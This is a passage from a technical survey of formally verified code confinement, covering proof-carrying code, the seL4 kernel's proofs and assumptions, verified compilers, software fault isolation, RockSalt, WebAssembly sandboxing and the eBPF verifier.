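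In *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003) counted 2,668 lines that the host still has to trust, made up of 803 lines of C for the checker and 1,865 lines of specification. More than half of the specification described what the Sparc processor's instructions do. By their count, Special J had a trusted computing base of 36,000 lines, and ordinary Java virtual machines had between 50,000 and 200,000. They also cite a finding that early Java browsers averaged one security bug per 3,000 lines. At that rate, we would expect about 12 such bugs in Special J and about one in the foundational system, though a careful team working on 803 lines of C presumably makes fewer such errors per line than the browser makers did.

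The C compiler could still introduce a fault into the checker, by accident or on purpose. The team noted that the compiled checker has only about 3,900 instructions, few enough for a person to read. They took such faults seriously because a hostile producer can study the checker, look for a bug and design a proof to exploit it. The host must also trust every definition in the theorem, including those that specify how each instruction behaves.

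In *Prototyping Proof Carrying Code*, Wildmoser, Nipkow and colleagues kept the generator and proved in Isabelle that it is sound. They tried it on a small assembly language, with a policy against arithmetic overflow. Keeping the generator makes each program's proof simpler than in Appel's version, but the host must now trust Isabelle's proof checker and trust that the generator it runs matches the one in the proof.

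According to Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code*, a history of the project, work began in 1999 and all the pieces were in place by 2005. The finished system compiled programs in one language, Standard ML, to machine code for one processor, the Sparc, with a proof of one fairly basic property, memory safety. Its techniques outlasted it, and later frameworks for proving programs correct, such as Iris and VST, build on them.

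### The size of proofs

The proofs in the 1996 experiment were small because the filters were small. Necula and Lee warned that a proof can grow exponentially with the size of the program if the code contains a long series of branches. Each branch doubles the number of cases to prove, so 20 in a row can produce about a million. Stating a condition that must hold partway through the code, as is done for loops, lets each part be proved separately and prevents most of this growth.

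Another reason foundational proofs are large is that they have to build everything from basic logic. Appel and colleagues tested their checker on a collection of lemmas for proofs about real Sparc programs. The collection had 287,285 lines when written out in full, and the checker took about ten seconds to check it on a 1 GHz computer.

Much of a written proof is repetition. A step that infers B from "A implies B" and A has to state both formulas, even though the checker could usually work them out from the neighbouring lines. One of Necula's methods leaves out the parts that a simple algorithm can reconstruct. Where several reconstructions are possible, a later method has the producer send only the number of the right one. If four rules could apply at a step, two bits are enough to choose between them. But reconstruction requires more code in the checker, and the host must trust that code.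 Appel and colleagues preferred larger proofs and a smaller checker, and saved space by storing each repeated formula only once.

They also proposed a way to avoid sending the large proof with every program. The producer would first send the typing rules for its assembly language, along with proofs of those rules from basic logic, and the host would check the proofs once. After that, each program would need only a short derivation from the typing rules. A preliminary version added 366 lines of C to the checker. The approach works well when many programs come from one compiler, but a program that needs an argument outside the typing rules would still have to come with its own proof.

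### Why it saw little use

General proof-carrying code stayed mostly in research prototypes. The effort of producing proofs seems a more important reason than their size, which was probably not decisive because the filters' proofs were tiny and compression helped with larger ones. Compilers could prove type safety automatically, but Java's verifier already checked that property well enough for most hosts, without a separate proof. Proof-carrying code had an advantage for richer properties, but proving those required a person to find loop conditions and often to guide the prover. The producer had to do this work, while the host got most of the benefit.

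Hosts also had easier ways to protect themselves. Software fault isolation gave them memory safety while slowing programs only modestly, and it accepted code from any producer that let a simple tool insert the checks. A digital signature was probably even quicker to check than a proof, and a producer could make one almost instantly for any program. Necula and Lee pointed out that a signature shows where code came from, not whether it is safe, since a firm can also sign a faulty program. But a signature may be enough for a host's owner who already trusts the firm.

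Linux now accepts kernel extensions through eBPF, a descendant of the BSD Packet Filter. A checker in the kernel analyses the code without a proof from the producer. *Rex*, by Jia, Qin and colleagues, describes how this checker rejects some safe extensions. A supplied proof could allow the kernel to accept many of them, but Linux's developers chose a method that requires less work from producers, even though it means trusting a much larger checker.

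### What AI-written proofs would change

If language models can find loop conditions and proofs with little effort, they remove the largest of these burdens. They would help most with properties beyond type safety, where compilers could do little. Signatures also become less attractive when a model writes the program, because they identify only the system that produced the code, and the same system can produce both safe and unsafe programs.

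Checking a proof still takes time, which matters more for short-lived code. The 1996 TCP filter had to process 1,200 packets before it saved enough time to make up for checking its proof, even compared with a slow interpreter. A generated program that is replaced after 100 packets would never reach that point, and the host would do better to interpret it. Long proofs also remain a burden for the host, and a model may well produce longer ones than a person would if nothing limits their length.

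Making proofs easier to produce would not correct a faulty policy either. To stop filters from reading up to seven bytes past the end of a packet, the host's owner would have to notice the gap in the precondition and replace `i < r2` with `i + 8 ≤ r2`. A filter could then no longer read the last byte of a 65-byte packet, because the only word that contains it extends past the end of the packet.

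## What does a verified kernel guarantee?

Proof-carrying code needs a proof for every program. A host's owner can instead verify the operating system kernel once and run programs without proofs on top of it. The kernel runs in the processor's privileged mode and controls which memory and devices every other program can reach. If it does this correctly, it limits what all those programs can do, whoever or whatever wrote them.

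The main example is seL4, a kernel from Sydney. Its developers finished the first proof of its code on 29 July 2009, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. It is a microkernel, which means that it provides only a few basic functions, while ordinary programs handle file systems, networking and device drivers. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines, about a thousandth of a conventional kernel. Small size alone would not make it safe, because at Heiser's rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, it would still contain between 10 and 36 bugs. Commercial microkernel systems such as QNX and INTEGRITY have had critical vulnerabilities.

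### The chain of proofs

The specification describes what each kernel call does, such as sending a message or starting a program, but not how. The central theorem, called functional correctness, is that the C code refines the specification, which means the code can do only what the specification allows.

Suppose the specification keeps the programs that are ready to run in a plain list, and the call "stop program 7" removes 7 from it. The C code might store the same list as records scattered through memory, each holding the addresses of its two neighbours, and remove 7 by changing two of those addresses. To prove refinement, we first define when memory represents a list. We then prove that if memory represents the list before the call, it represents the list without 7 afterwards. With such a proof for every call, memory matches the specification after any sequence of calls, for the same reason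 that Hoare's loop condition holds after any number of passes. The theorem also rules out crashes and writes past the end of an array.

A kernel can match its specification and still be insecure if the specification is bad. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* describes further proofs that seL4's specification enforces integrity, confidentiality and availability. Availability means that no program can interfere with another program's access to resources.

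Heiser notes that these results carry over to the C code because the code refines the specification. This is straightforward for integrity. Confidentiality is a form of noninterference, which ordinary refinement can break, so confidentiality carries over only if the proof uses a version of noninterference that refinement preserves.

The processor runs machine code, not C. The original paper, *seL4: Formal Verification of an Operating-System Kernel*, assumed that the compiler was correct. That was a large assumption, since GCC has hundreds of thousands of lines. The definition of C is also ambiguous, so GCC could give a line a different meaning from the one used in the proof. The seL4 team later removed the assumption for some processors by translation validation, which checks the output of each compilation instead of proving the compiler correct.

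For example, the C code might multiply x by 8, and GCC might compile this to an instruction that shifts the bits of x three places to the left. The validation tools take the meaning that the proof gives to the C code and a formal definition of the processor's instructions, and try to prove that both versions give the same result for every x. If GCC had shifted the bits by only two places, no such proof would exist and the check would fail. A compiler bug therefore causes the kernel to be rejected instead of making it insecure, as with the certifying compilers in the last section. This step relies partly on automatic solvers, which the seL4 Foundation trusts somewhat less than Isabelle, the system that checks the rest of the chain.

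### What the proof cost

Heiser reports that proving seL4's functional correctness took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code. Kleppmann and others cite 20 person-years for the same project. Heiser's figure excludes work on reusable frameworks, which presumably accounts for the difference. The lower figure is therefore the better planning estimate for a team that can reuse those frameworks, and the higher one for a team that has to build its own. The seL4 proofs have since grown to well over a million lines, as the team added properties and processors.

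The effort grows with roughly the square of the specification's size. A conventional kernel has about a thousand times as much code as seL4. If its specification were also a thousand times larger, the same kind of proof would take a million times the effort, or 11 million person-years. Dividing the kernel into separate modules would reduce this a great deal, but nobody is likely to verify all of Linux this way. (Heiser argues that 11 person-years is no more than the cost of developing high-assurance software by traditional methods, which give no guarantee.)

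### Capabilities

The kernel decides what a program may do by checking its capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names one object and the holder's rights over it, such as the right to read a particular frame (a fixed-size block of memory) or send on a particular channel. The kernel keeps the tokens in its own memory, and programs refer to them by position. A program that asks to use its fifth capability when it has only four gets an error.

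When the system starts, the kernel gives the capabilities for all free memory to one initial program, which divides them among the others. To create a thread, a separate line of execution, a program must give up some of its own memory for the kernel's record of that thread. A hostile program that creates thousands of threads therefore uses up only its own memory. Any program that holds a capability can pass on a copy with the same or fewer rights, and can later revoke the copy.

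Most operating systems instead keep a list of who may use each object, which makes them prone to the confused deputy attack. Suppose a printing service may write to the billing file, and a customer without that right asks it to save a document under the billing file's name. The system checks the list, finds that the service has permission, and lets it overwrite the bills. In a capability system, the customer would have to give the service a capability for the destination file, and the customer has none for the billing file. According to Heiser, who leads research on seL4, every other verified kernel uses lists and is vulnerable to this attack.

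### An untrusted driver

Heiser describes a design for a shop's payment terminal that reuses a Linux graphics driver. The designer runs Linux and the driver in a virtual machine, a software imitation of a complete computer, so that the driver needs no changes. Let us suppose that the driver is hostile and that the virtual machine has the following capabilities:

- 16,384 frames of 4 KiB each, or 64 MiB of memory in total, which it can read and write.
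- One channel to the payment program, which sends it the text to display and waits for a reply when the text is on the screen.

The payment program has its own memory, a channel to the network and a channel to a component that stores the shop's secret key.

The driver first tries to overwrite the amount in the payment program's memory. The processor looks up every address in a table that only the kernel can change, and the kernel adds a frame to the table only if the program has a capability for that frame. The driver has no capability for the payment program's frames, so the processor blocks the write. The integrity theorem also covers every indirect route through the kernel, including sequences of calls that no designer thought to test.

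If the proof's assumptions hold and the owner set up the capabilities as described, the driver cannot:

- read or write the memory of the kernel, the payment program or the key store;
- contact the network or the key store directly;
- acquire a capability unless some program with the right to grant it does so;
- crash the kernel or use up its memory.

Taking over all of Linux would not help the driver, because Linux has only the virtual machine's capabilities. Taking over the monitor, the program that imitates the computer's hardware for Linux, would not help either, because each virtual machine has its own monitor.

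The driver still controls the screen, though. It can:

- display a price of 12 while the terminal charges 120, so that the customer confirms the wrong payment;
- never reply, which stops the payment program unless its author included a time limit;
- keep a record of every text it receives;
- send a malformed reply. If the payment program reserves 16 bytes for the reply and copies 40, the driver may be able to take over the payment program, along with its channels to the network and the key store.

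The kernel behaves correctly in all of these cases. It would also behave correctly if the payment program sent the secret key to the driver by mistake, because the owner authorized that channel and the confidentiality theorem does not restrict what passes through it.

The confidentiality theorem applies only between the security domains of seL4's scheduler, which are groups of programs that run in separate time slots. An owner who puts the driver and the key store in the same domain gets no confidentiality guarantee between them. For some configurations, a verified tool sets up the capabilities from a written description when the system starts. It ensures that the system matches the description, but the owner still has to write a description that gives the driver only one channel.

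### What the proofs assume

Besides correct proof tools, the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists these main conditions:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm processors, and a similar amount on others, are correct. Most of this code handles entry to and exit from the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and put it into a valid initial state.
- The code that manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations works correctly and does not otherwise affect the kernel.
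- The hardware follows its specification, and nobody has tampered with it.
- No device writes to memory that it should leave alone.

For confidentiality, the proof also covers only the channels in its model of the hardware, which leaves out timing.

The list is unlikely to omit any C code by accident. *Which code is verified?*, a discussion on the project's forum, explains that every C function in a verified kernel has a proof, has an explicit assumption in place of one, or is never called. If any function met none of these conditions, the overall proof would fail.

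The last condition in the list matters most for the payment terminal. Many devices use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read and write memory without going through the table that the processor checks. If the display hardware can do this, the hostile driver can instruct it to copy data over the payment program's memory, or over the kernel, without the kernel detecting it. *What the Proofs Assume* therefore requires formal verification of any driver for such a device, which is the work the designer hoped to avoid by using a virtual machine.

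The usual alternative is an IOMMU, a hardware unit that limits which memory each device can reach. Heiser relies on one when he writes that a driver in a virtual machine cannot compromise the rest of the system. But no verified configuration covers the IOMMU, according to the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations*. His claim therefore depends partly on unproved code and its settings. The owner can avoid this by giving untrusted programs only devices that cannot use DMA.

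Meier, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *seL4 as a CPU Driver*, object that seL4's hardware assumptions do not match real chips. A modern chip contains several small processors besides the main one, and each runs its manufacturer's unpublished software. Their example is the i.MX 8X, a chip for embedded systems. Some of these processors can access main memory, so a fault in their software could overwrite a fault-free kernel. Meier and colleagues propose formally describing which parts of a chip can access which memory, and deriving from that description the list of software the owner has to trust. This seems better than a general assumption that devices behave correctly, because it would show the owner of a particular chip whether that assumption is plausible.

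Some of the assumptions have already turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) reports a flaw in cache management on 32-bit Arm that was present in all earlier versions. A program with the right capabilities could crash the whole system by mapping a frame into memory, removing the mapping and then asking the kernel to perform a cache operation on that frame. Even verified configurations were affected, because the proof assumed that cache operations were correct.

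### Which versions have proofs

Andronick points out in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that someone who downloads seL4 does not necessarily have a verified kernel. Each proof applies to one processor family with particular settings. The table combines the Foundation's list of configurations with the proofs the team has finished since.

| Configuration | Finished proofs | Can it run virtual machines? |
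|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, compiled code | No |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualization | Functional correctness | Yes |
| 64-bit Arm | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality | Yes |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, compiled code | No |
| 64-bit RISC-V, real-time version | Functional correctness | No |
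| 64-bit Intel | Functional correctness, without the fast route for common messages | No |
| Any processor with several cores in use | None | – |

In March 2026, Heiser expected the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm to be finished by the middle of the year. Proofcraft, a company founded by leaders of the original verification, has now completed it. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) explain that virtual machines made the work harder because their state includes values in the processor's registers, which can remain there after the kernel switches to another program. The proof had to show that the next program cannot read them.

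The payment terminal therefore needs the 64-bit Arm version, the only one that has both virtual machine support and the security proofs. That version has no finished proof for the compiled code, so the owner again has to trust GCC to compile the kernel correctly.

The owner might also want to limit the driver's processor time. The real-time version of seL4 can do this, for example by allowing a program 2 microseconds in every 10, or 20 percent. Proofcraft has proved functional correctness for this version on RISC-V, and the port of the proof to 64-bit Arm is still in progress. No verified configuration yet combines virtual machines, the security proofs and time budgets. (The seL4 team has also calculated the longest time that a call to the kernel can take. The original analysis was for Arm processors that are now mostly obsolete, and the team recently repeated it for 64-bit RISC-V.)

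The lack of a multicore proof is probably the most serious limit for ordinary computers, nearly all of which have several cores. The team is working on a design in which each core runs its own copy of the kernel, so that most of the single-core proof can stay as it is. Until that design is verified, the owner has to leave all but one core unused or accept an unverified kernel.

The difference between verified and unverified versions has practical consequences. The 16.0.0 release also fixed a flaw in the unverified Intel version with virtualization. A hostile virtual machine working with its monitor could run code of its choice in kernel mode. On that version, our hostile driver could have taken over the whole terminal if it had also controlled its monitor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes another flaw in Intel virtualization, present since version 4.0.0,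 that allowed a program to crash the kernel.

At least one company is trying to extend the proofs to cloud computing, where hostile customers may share a machine. Neutrality is building Atoll, a hosting platform based on seL4, and advertises a mathematical proof of isolation between customers' workloads. The Foundation's announcement of Atoll does not give the theorem, its assumptions or the processors it covers. Without these details, a customer cannot tell whether the proof deals with multiple cores and DMA, both of which matter a great deal on a server.

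### The record in use

The seL4 Foundation reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, and no integrity defect since the integrity proof. This record covers about 10,000 lines of code, hundreds of tests for every change, and more than a decade of deployment. The Foundation is describing its own product, but it also reports defects in every area the proofs don't cover, namely hardware assumptions, compiler assumptions and boot code. This contrast is better evidence than the clean record alone, because the same team wrote the proved and unproved code and the same users tried to break both.

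The kernel's next release, 17.0.0, followed an audit of the code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic, an AI company, reported several of the problems. Attackers can presumably run similar searches, and they can use the list of assumptions to decide where to look.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, has supported work on seL4 for years, including through HACMS, its programme on high-assurance software for military vehicles. In 2021 it invited visitors to the DEF CON hacker conference to "steal this drone". According to Heiser, nobody compromised the system, which ran on seL4.

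A challenge like this tests things that the kernel proof leaves out, such as the radio link, the distribution of capabilities and the programs above the kernel. But it gives only a weak limit on the chance of a successful attack. If 50 conference visitors had tried and failed, a standard statistical rule would put a similar attacker's chance of success below about 6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That limit would not apply to a government team with a year to prepare. The cache flaw on 32-bit Arm was already in the kernel in 2021 but became known only five years later.

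The carmaker NIO has used seL4 in production cars since 2024, starting with the ONVO L60. Heiser also reports uses in national security systems and in an aircraft communication system. Researchers at ABB, which makes equipment for power grids and railways, have evaluated seL4 for protection and control systems. These uses show that the kernel is fast and reliable enough for commercial products, which many people doubted verified software could be. They are weak evidence that it resists attack, because we do not know how many capable attackers have tried to break it. Whether the proofs apply to a given car depends on the processor, the settings, and whether the kernel uses more than one core.

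Adoption has been slow because the kernel comes with no file system, network software or drivers. Heiser calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Most of the successful products built on it so far came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several of their graduates.

### Programs above the kernel

To guarantee that the terminal displays the amount it charges, someone would have to verify the payment program and the display driver, and then connect those proofs to the kernel proof. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) explains why the connection is difficult.

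The payment program sends the text to the driver and then calls the kernel to wait for a reply. A proof about the payment program treats this as a single step: before the call there is no reply, and after it the reply has arrived. The kernel's specification divides the work differently. It describes one entry into the kernel at a time:

1. The payment program calls "receive". The kernel finds no message, marks the program as waiting and starts another program.
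2. Other programs make any number of calls, and devices interrupt the processor.
3. The driver sends its reply. The kernel marks the payment program as ready and eventually runs it again.

The single step in the program's proof therefore corresponds to many steps in the kernel's specification, most of which involve unrelated programs. According to Sison, verifying such waiting calls is an unsolved problem when one program waits for another.

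His group is trying to solve it with capabilities. For each program, they define the part of the kernel's state that matters to it, such as its capabilities, memory and waiting messages. They try to prove that unrelated programs lack the capabilities to change that part. If the proof succeeds, nothing in step 2 affects the payment program, and steps 1 and 3 together have the same effect as the single step. By July 2026 they had proved several of the necessary facts about the "receive" call but were still working on how to combine the calls.

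Other teams verify individual programs and assume that the kernel behaves as expected. Engineers at the software company Galois, for example, verified an existing Ethernet driver written in C. They replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had minimal specifications, so their proof does not depend on the kernel's real specification. If a stand-in differs from the real call, the driver proof and the kernel proof can both be valid while the combined system fails.

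Small programs are easier to verify. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on seL4, has an Ethernet driver with 569 lines of code, while the Linux driver for the same hardware has 4,775. Most other LionsOS components have fewer than 500 lines. Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to be complete in 2027.

A driver's proof also needs a model of the device. The Galois team based its model on Intel's datasheet, but Liam Murphy of UNSW Sydney, Heiser's university, warns in the conference abstracts that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. His group derives its model from the hardware design's source code, which it can do because the chip is open source. A manufacturer that buys its display controller from another company usually has only the datasheet.

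## How do verified compilers and sandboxes confine code?

seL4 confines a program from outside, with the help of the processor's memory protection. Browsers and cloud services often run untrusted code inside one of their own processes instead, because switching between processes is slow. The kernel gives everything in a process the same rights, so the limit on the untrusted code has to come from its machine instructions. A compiler usually writes those instructions, which makes it the natural place to start.

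### What a verified compiler guarantees

CompCert is a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and others wrote and proved correct in Rocq, then called Coq. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) names its central property semantic preservation, which means that the compiled code behaves as the definition of the source language prescribes. For a source program S and its compiled version T, the theorem reads roughly:

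`if CompCert compiles S to T and S has no undefined behaviour, then every behaviour of T is a behaviour of S`

A behaviour consists of the program's inputs and outputs and whether it finishes. Undefined behaviour is anything the C standard sets no requirements for, such as dividing by zero or writing past the end of an array.

CompCert translates a program in a series of passes, each with its own proof. *Formally Verified Native Code Generation in an Effectful JIT* (2022) explains the proof method, called forward simulation. For each step of the program before the pass, the proof shows that there are matching steps in the program after it. Sometimes there are none, because the pass has deleted a useless instruction. If unmatched steps could continue forever, a source program that loops endlessly could match a compiled program that does nothing. The proof therefore assigns each source state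 a measure that falls with every unmatched step and can't fall forever.

According to *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination* (2021), CompCert appeals to aircraft software developers, who otherwise often switch off nearly all optimization to make certification easier. CompCert produces slower code than GCC, though. Developers adapted seL4 so that CompCert could compile it, but the result was too slow.

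CompCert's proof ends at assembly language, so its users still have to trust the assembler and linker. Testers have found bugs in CompCert, but only in parts without a proof. CakeML, which Ramana Kumar and others presented in 2014, has a proof that extends to machine code. Its source language belongs to the ML family, and its type checker rejects programs that could do something undefined, so the proof covers every program the compiler accepts. The proof does allow the compiled program to stop early if memory runs out.

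CakeML can compile itself. Its developers ran the compiler on its own source code inside the proof system HOL4. This produced machine code for the compiler and a proof that this code implements the verified algorithm. By contrast, Rocq translates CompCert into OCaml, and an unverified compiler then turns the OCaml into the machine code that users run.

### Why correct compilation does not confine a program

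Suppose a hostile producer supplies C code that writes to position 5,000 of a 16-byte array. This is undefined behaviour, so CompCert's theorem does not apply. The compiled code will probably write to whatever lies at that distance from the array, and the producer can choose the distance to overwrite the host's data.

Ruling out undefined behaviour would not be enough to confine a program. A program that deletes the user's files can be well-defined C, and a correct compiler turns it into machine code that deletes them. A CakeML program can also delete them if the host lets it call a function that deletes files.

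*Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) treats compiler correctness and sandboxing as separate properties. Correctness means that the compiled code behaves as the input program specifies, while sandboxing restricts what the compiled code can do, even if the input program was written to attack the host.

### Software fault isolation

Software fault isolation, which Robert Wahbe and others introduced in 1993, enforces such a limit with extra instructions. Suppose the host gives a program the 256 bytes of memory from address 4,096 to address 4,351. The size is a power of two and the start is a multiple of the size, so all these addresses have the same upper bits and differ only in the last eight. Before each write, a tool inserts two instructions:

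1. Keep only the last eight bits of the address, which leaves a number from 0 to 255.
2. Set the upper bits to those of the region, which here adds 4,096.

If the program writes to address 4,200, the first instruction reduces the address to 104 and the second restores it to 4,200, so the permitted write goes through unchanged. If the program tries to write to the host's data at 5,000, the first instruction reduces the address to 136 and the second changes it to 4,232, so the program damages its own data instead of the host's.

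A hostile program might jump straight to the write, skipping the two instructions. The original design guards against this by reserving a register for the masked address. After such a jump, the register still holds an address from an earlier masking, which is inside the region. The tool also masks jump targets so that the program can't jump into the host's code.

Before running the code, the host checks that it contains all the required instructions. The host therefore has to trust the checker, but not the compiler or the tool that inserted the instructions.

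### Native Client and RockSalt

Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, so a program can hide one instruction inside another. The five hexadecimal bytes B8 CD 80 00 00 load the number 32,973 into a register. If a program jumps to the second byte, the processor reads CD 80, which is a call to the kernel on 32-bit Linux. A checker that reads the code only from the beginning would miss this call.

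Google's Native Client, which ran machine code from web pages in Chrome, masked the target address of every computed jump so that it was a multiple of 32. A jump to 1,000 became a jump to 992. The compiler padded the code so that an instruction began at every such address, and kept each mask and its jump in the same 32-byte block so that no computed jump could land between them. Memory accesses needed no masks on 32-bit x86 because the processor's segment registers limited them, so the checker only had to make sure that the program never changed or bypassed those registers.

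Early versions of Google's checker had exploitable bugs, which participants in a Google contest found. Morrisett, Tan and colleagues, in *RockSalt*, replaced it with a verified one in 2012. RockSalt starts at the first byte and compares the code with three patterns:

- a mask followed immediately by a jump through the same register;
- a permitted instruction that does not jump;
- a jump to a fixed address.

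If nothing matches, the checker rejects the program. Otherwise, it records where the instruction starts and moves on to the next. At the end, it confirms that every address that is a multiple of 32 and every fixed jump target is the recorded start of an instruction.

The proof depends on a condition that holds throughout the run, like Hoare's loop condition. The condition is that the segment registers have their original values, the code is unchanged, and the next instruction is one that the checker matched. Morrisett and colleagues proved in Rocq that this condition holds again after every instruction, or after two if the program executes a mask and a jump. Their definitions took about 5,000 lines and their proofs another 10,000.

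The team generated the pattern tables automatically and proved correct both the tables and the roughly 80 lines of Rocq that use them. It then translated the Rocq by hand into fewer than 100 lines of C, which the host has to trust. The C code comprises the main loop with its final check, a routine that runs the tables, and a routine that reads the target of each fixed jump. The team tested the C version against Google's checker on more than 2,000 small generated programs, and the results always matched. On a program of about 200,000 lines, RockSalt took 0.24 seconds and Google's checker took 0.90, although RockSalt did not support floating-point instructions.

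The host also has to trust the C compiler, the code that sets up the segment registers, and the formal model of the processor, which contained errors. While proving that no byte sequence has two meanings, the team found a flipped bit in the model's encoding of one instruction, which testing with compiled programs had missed. Later, uwplse's *SaltShaker*, a tool that compares the model with another description of x86, checked more than 15,000 instruction variants and found seven more bugs. These bugs did not necessarily make RockSalt accept a dangerous program, but the proof could not rule that out. Later changes to the model also broke the proof, as gangtan notes in *CPUmodels*, the project's code repository.

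### What WebAssembly guarantees

In 2017 Google announced that it would phase out Native Client in most of Chrome in favour of WebAssembly, or Wasm. Wasm is an instruction set for an imaginary machine, and compilers for C, Rust, Go and many other languages can produce it. The host then compiles the Wasm to machine code, often while the page is loading. Bosamiya and colleagues count fewer than 200 instructions in Wasm and 1,500 to 6,000 in 64-bit x86, where the total depends on the counting method.

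A Wasm program, called a module, keeps most of its data in a linear memory, a single block of bytes numbered from 0. An access past the end causes a trap, which stops the module. No Wasm instruction can refer to the host's memory. The module's code and return addresses also lie outside the linear memory, so it can't overwrite them.

The type system limits jumps and calls. A jump can go only to the start or end of an enclosing block, never to an arbitrary address. To call a function chosen at run time, the module gives the function's position in a table, and the machine traps if the position is out of range or the function there has the wrong type.

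WasmCert is a pair of formal definitions of WebAssembly (Wasm), one in Isabelle and one in Rocq. Both come with a proof of type soundness, meaning that a module that passes the type check always has a defined next step until it finishes or traps. Conrad Watt's original Isabelle proof, from 2018, revealed errors in the draft standard, which its designers then corrected. Watt also verified an interpreter, which runs Wasm without compiling it, but interpreters are slow.

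These proofs apply to Wasm as its specification defines it, but most hosts run machine code that an unverified compiler generated from Wasm. Bosamiya and colleagues list flaws in the Wasm implementations of Safari and Chrome, including one that would let an attacker read arbitrary memory.

### Checking the output or proving the compiler

One way to catch such flaws is to check each piece of compiled code, as RockSalt does. Johnson, Thien and colleagues built VeriWasm for this purpose and describe it in *Доверя́й, но проверя́й* (Russian for "trust, but verify"). They point out that the proof of CompCert alone took 100,000 lines and six person-years, and that optimizing compilers used in industry are even harder to verify.

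VeriWasm checks the output of Lucet, a compiler from the cloud company Fastly. Lucet reserves 8 GB of addresses for each module so that the compiled code doesn't have to compare each address with the end of memory. The first 4 GB are for the linear memory, and the rest are a guard area where any access causes a fault. The compiled code forms an address by adding two offsets to the start of the memory. If both offsets are non-negative and below 2^32, their sum is below 2^33, or 8 GB, so the access falls in either the module's memory or the guard area.

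VeriWasm tracks which registers in each function are guaranteed to hold a number below 2^32. A register qualifies, for example, after an instruction that clears its upper 32 bits. At each memory access, VeriWasm checks that the start address is right and that both offsets are below 2^32. It has similar rules for the stack, global variables and calls. The checks in the compiled code need not come immediately before the access, so Lucet can move them out of loops or remove duplicates, which Native Client's rules would not have allowed.

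VeriWasm rejected no safe code in tests on 119 modules, including 103 from Fastly's customers. The median check took under two seconds, which is fast enough for overnight builds but too slow for a browser that compiles code while the user waits. VeriWasm also caught all 11 known bugs it was tested on, which came from this and earlier sandboxes.

The soundness proof, in Rocq, covers the analysis of a simplified language with 19 instructions, but not the disassembler, which decodes bytes into instructions, or the translation into that language. The proof still exposed several omissions in early versions. For example, the tool had not checked that the register holding the start of memory still had the right value when one function called another.

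VeriWasm later missed CVE-2021-32629, a sandbox escape flaw in the Lucet and Wasmtime compilers. Bosamiya and colleagues trace this to a specification that handled signed numbers wrongly. For example, the 32-bit pattern for 4,294,967,288 also represents −8 if an instruction treats it as signed. As an unsigned offset, it is below 2^32 and passes the test, but as a signed offset, it points 8 bytes before the module's memory.

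Bosamiya and colleagues instead verified a compiler, vWasm. They wrote it in F*, a programming language with built-in support for proofs, and proved that its output stays within the sandbox for every Wasm input. The compiled code runs faster than an interpreter but slower than code from ordinary optimizing compilers.

The same team's other compiler, rWasm, produces code that runs closer to ordinary speed. It translates modules into safe Rust, a subset of Rust that rules out bad memory accesses, and the Rust compiler then checks the Rust code and compiles it. No one had to write a proof, but safety depends on the Rust compiler being correct, and that compiler is far larger than the parts that RockSalt left unproved.

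A verified compiler can use only a few simple machine instructions, so its proof needs only a small model of the processor. A checker must handle whatever instructions an independent compiler produces, but that compiler's developers can change its optimizations without redoing a proof. For a host whose compiler changes often, the checker seems more practical. An error in the processor model can invalidate either method's guarantee. Bosamiya and colleagues would ideally use both methods, which would at least catch errors that appear in only one of the models.

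### What a confined module can still do

Suppose a budgeting module, compiled from C, stores a payee's name in 16 bytes of its linear memory and the payment amount directly after it. Someone sends it an invoice with a 20-byte name, and the last four bytes overwrite the amount. Every write is inside the module's own memory, so Wasm allows it. *MSWasm* (Michael, 2022) warns that attackers can exploit such errors in Wasm almost as easily as in ordinary machine code, and proposes an extension that would track individual objects in that memory.

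The module can also misuse any function the host lets it import, so if it imports the bank's payment routine, it can pay the wrong amount.

The imported functions can also be faulty. A function that copies data from the module to a file receives a position and a length, and must check that the range they define lies within the linear memory. VeriWasm does not cover this supporting code, and the vWasm proof assumes that the host's functions are not too permissive. Neither tool covers timing leaks, nor does vWasm cover programs that use too much processor time.

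### How the eBPF checker tracks values

The eBPF verifier, which examines each eBPF program as it loads into the Linux kernel, is probably the most widely deployed check of untrusted kernel code. It follows the possible execution paths and accepts the program only if every memory access is safe and every path ends.

The Linux eBPF verifier can't try all 2^64 values of a register, so it stores a summary of the possible values. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) describes the summary's five parts. Four are ranges for the register's value, read as a signed or unsigned number of 64 or 32 bits. The fifth marks each bit as 0, 1 or unknown, so the pattern 01x0, where x is unknown, allows 4 and 6.

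Each instruction updates the summary. If a register lies between 2 and 6 and the program adds 10, the new range is 12 to 16. If it lies between 5 and 15 and the program tests whether it exceeds 10, the range is 11 to 15 on one branch and 5 to 10 on the other. Each part of the summary can also narrow the others. For example, the bit pattern 01x0 matches only 4 and 6, so it narrows a range of 2 to 6 down to 4 to 6.

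The summary does not record how two registers are related, and this makes the checker reject some safe programs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, give the example of a program that stores two stack traces, which are records of active function calls, in an 800-byte buffer:

```
n := write a trace of at most 800 bytes at buffer
if n < 0, stop
write a trace of at most 800 − n bytes at buffer + n
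```

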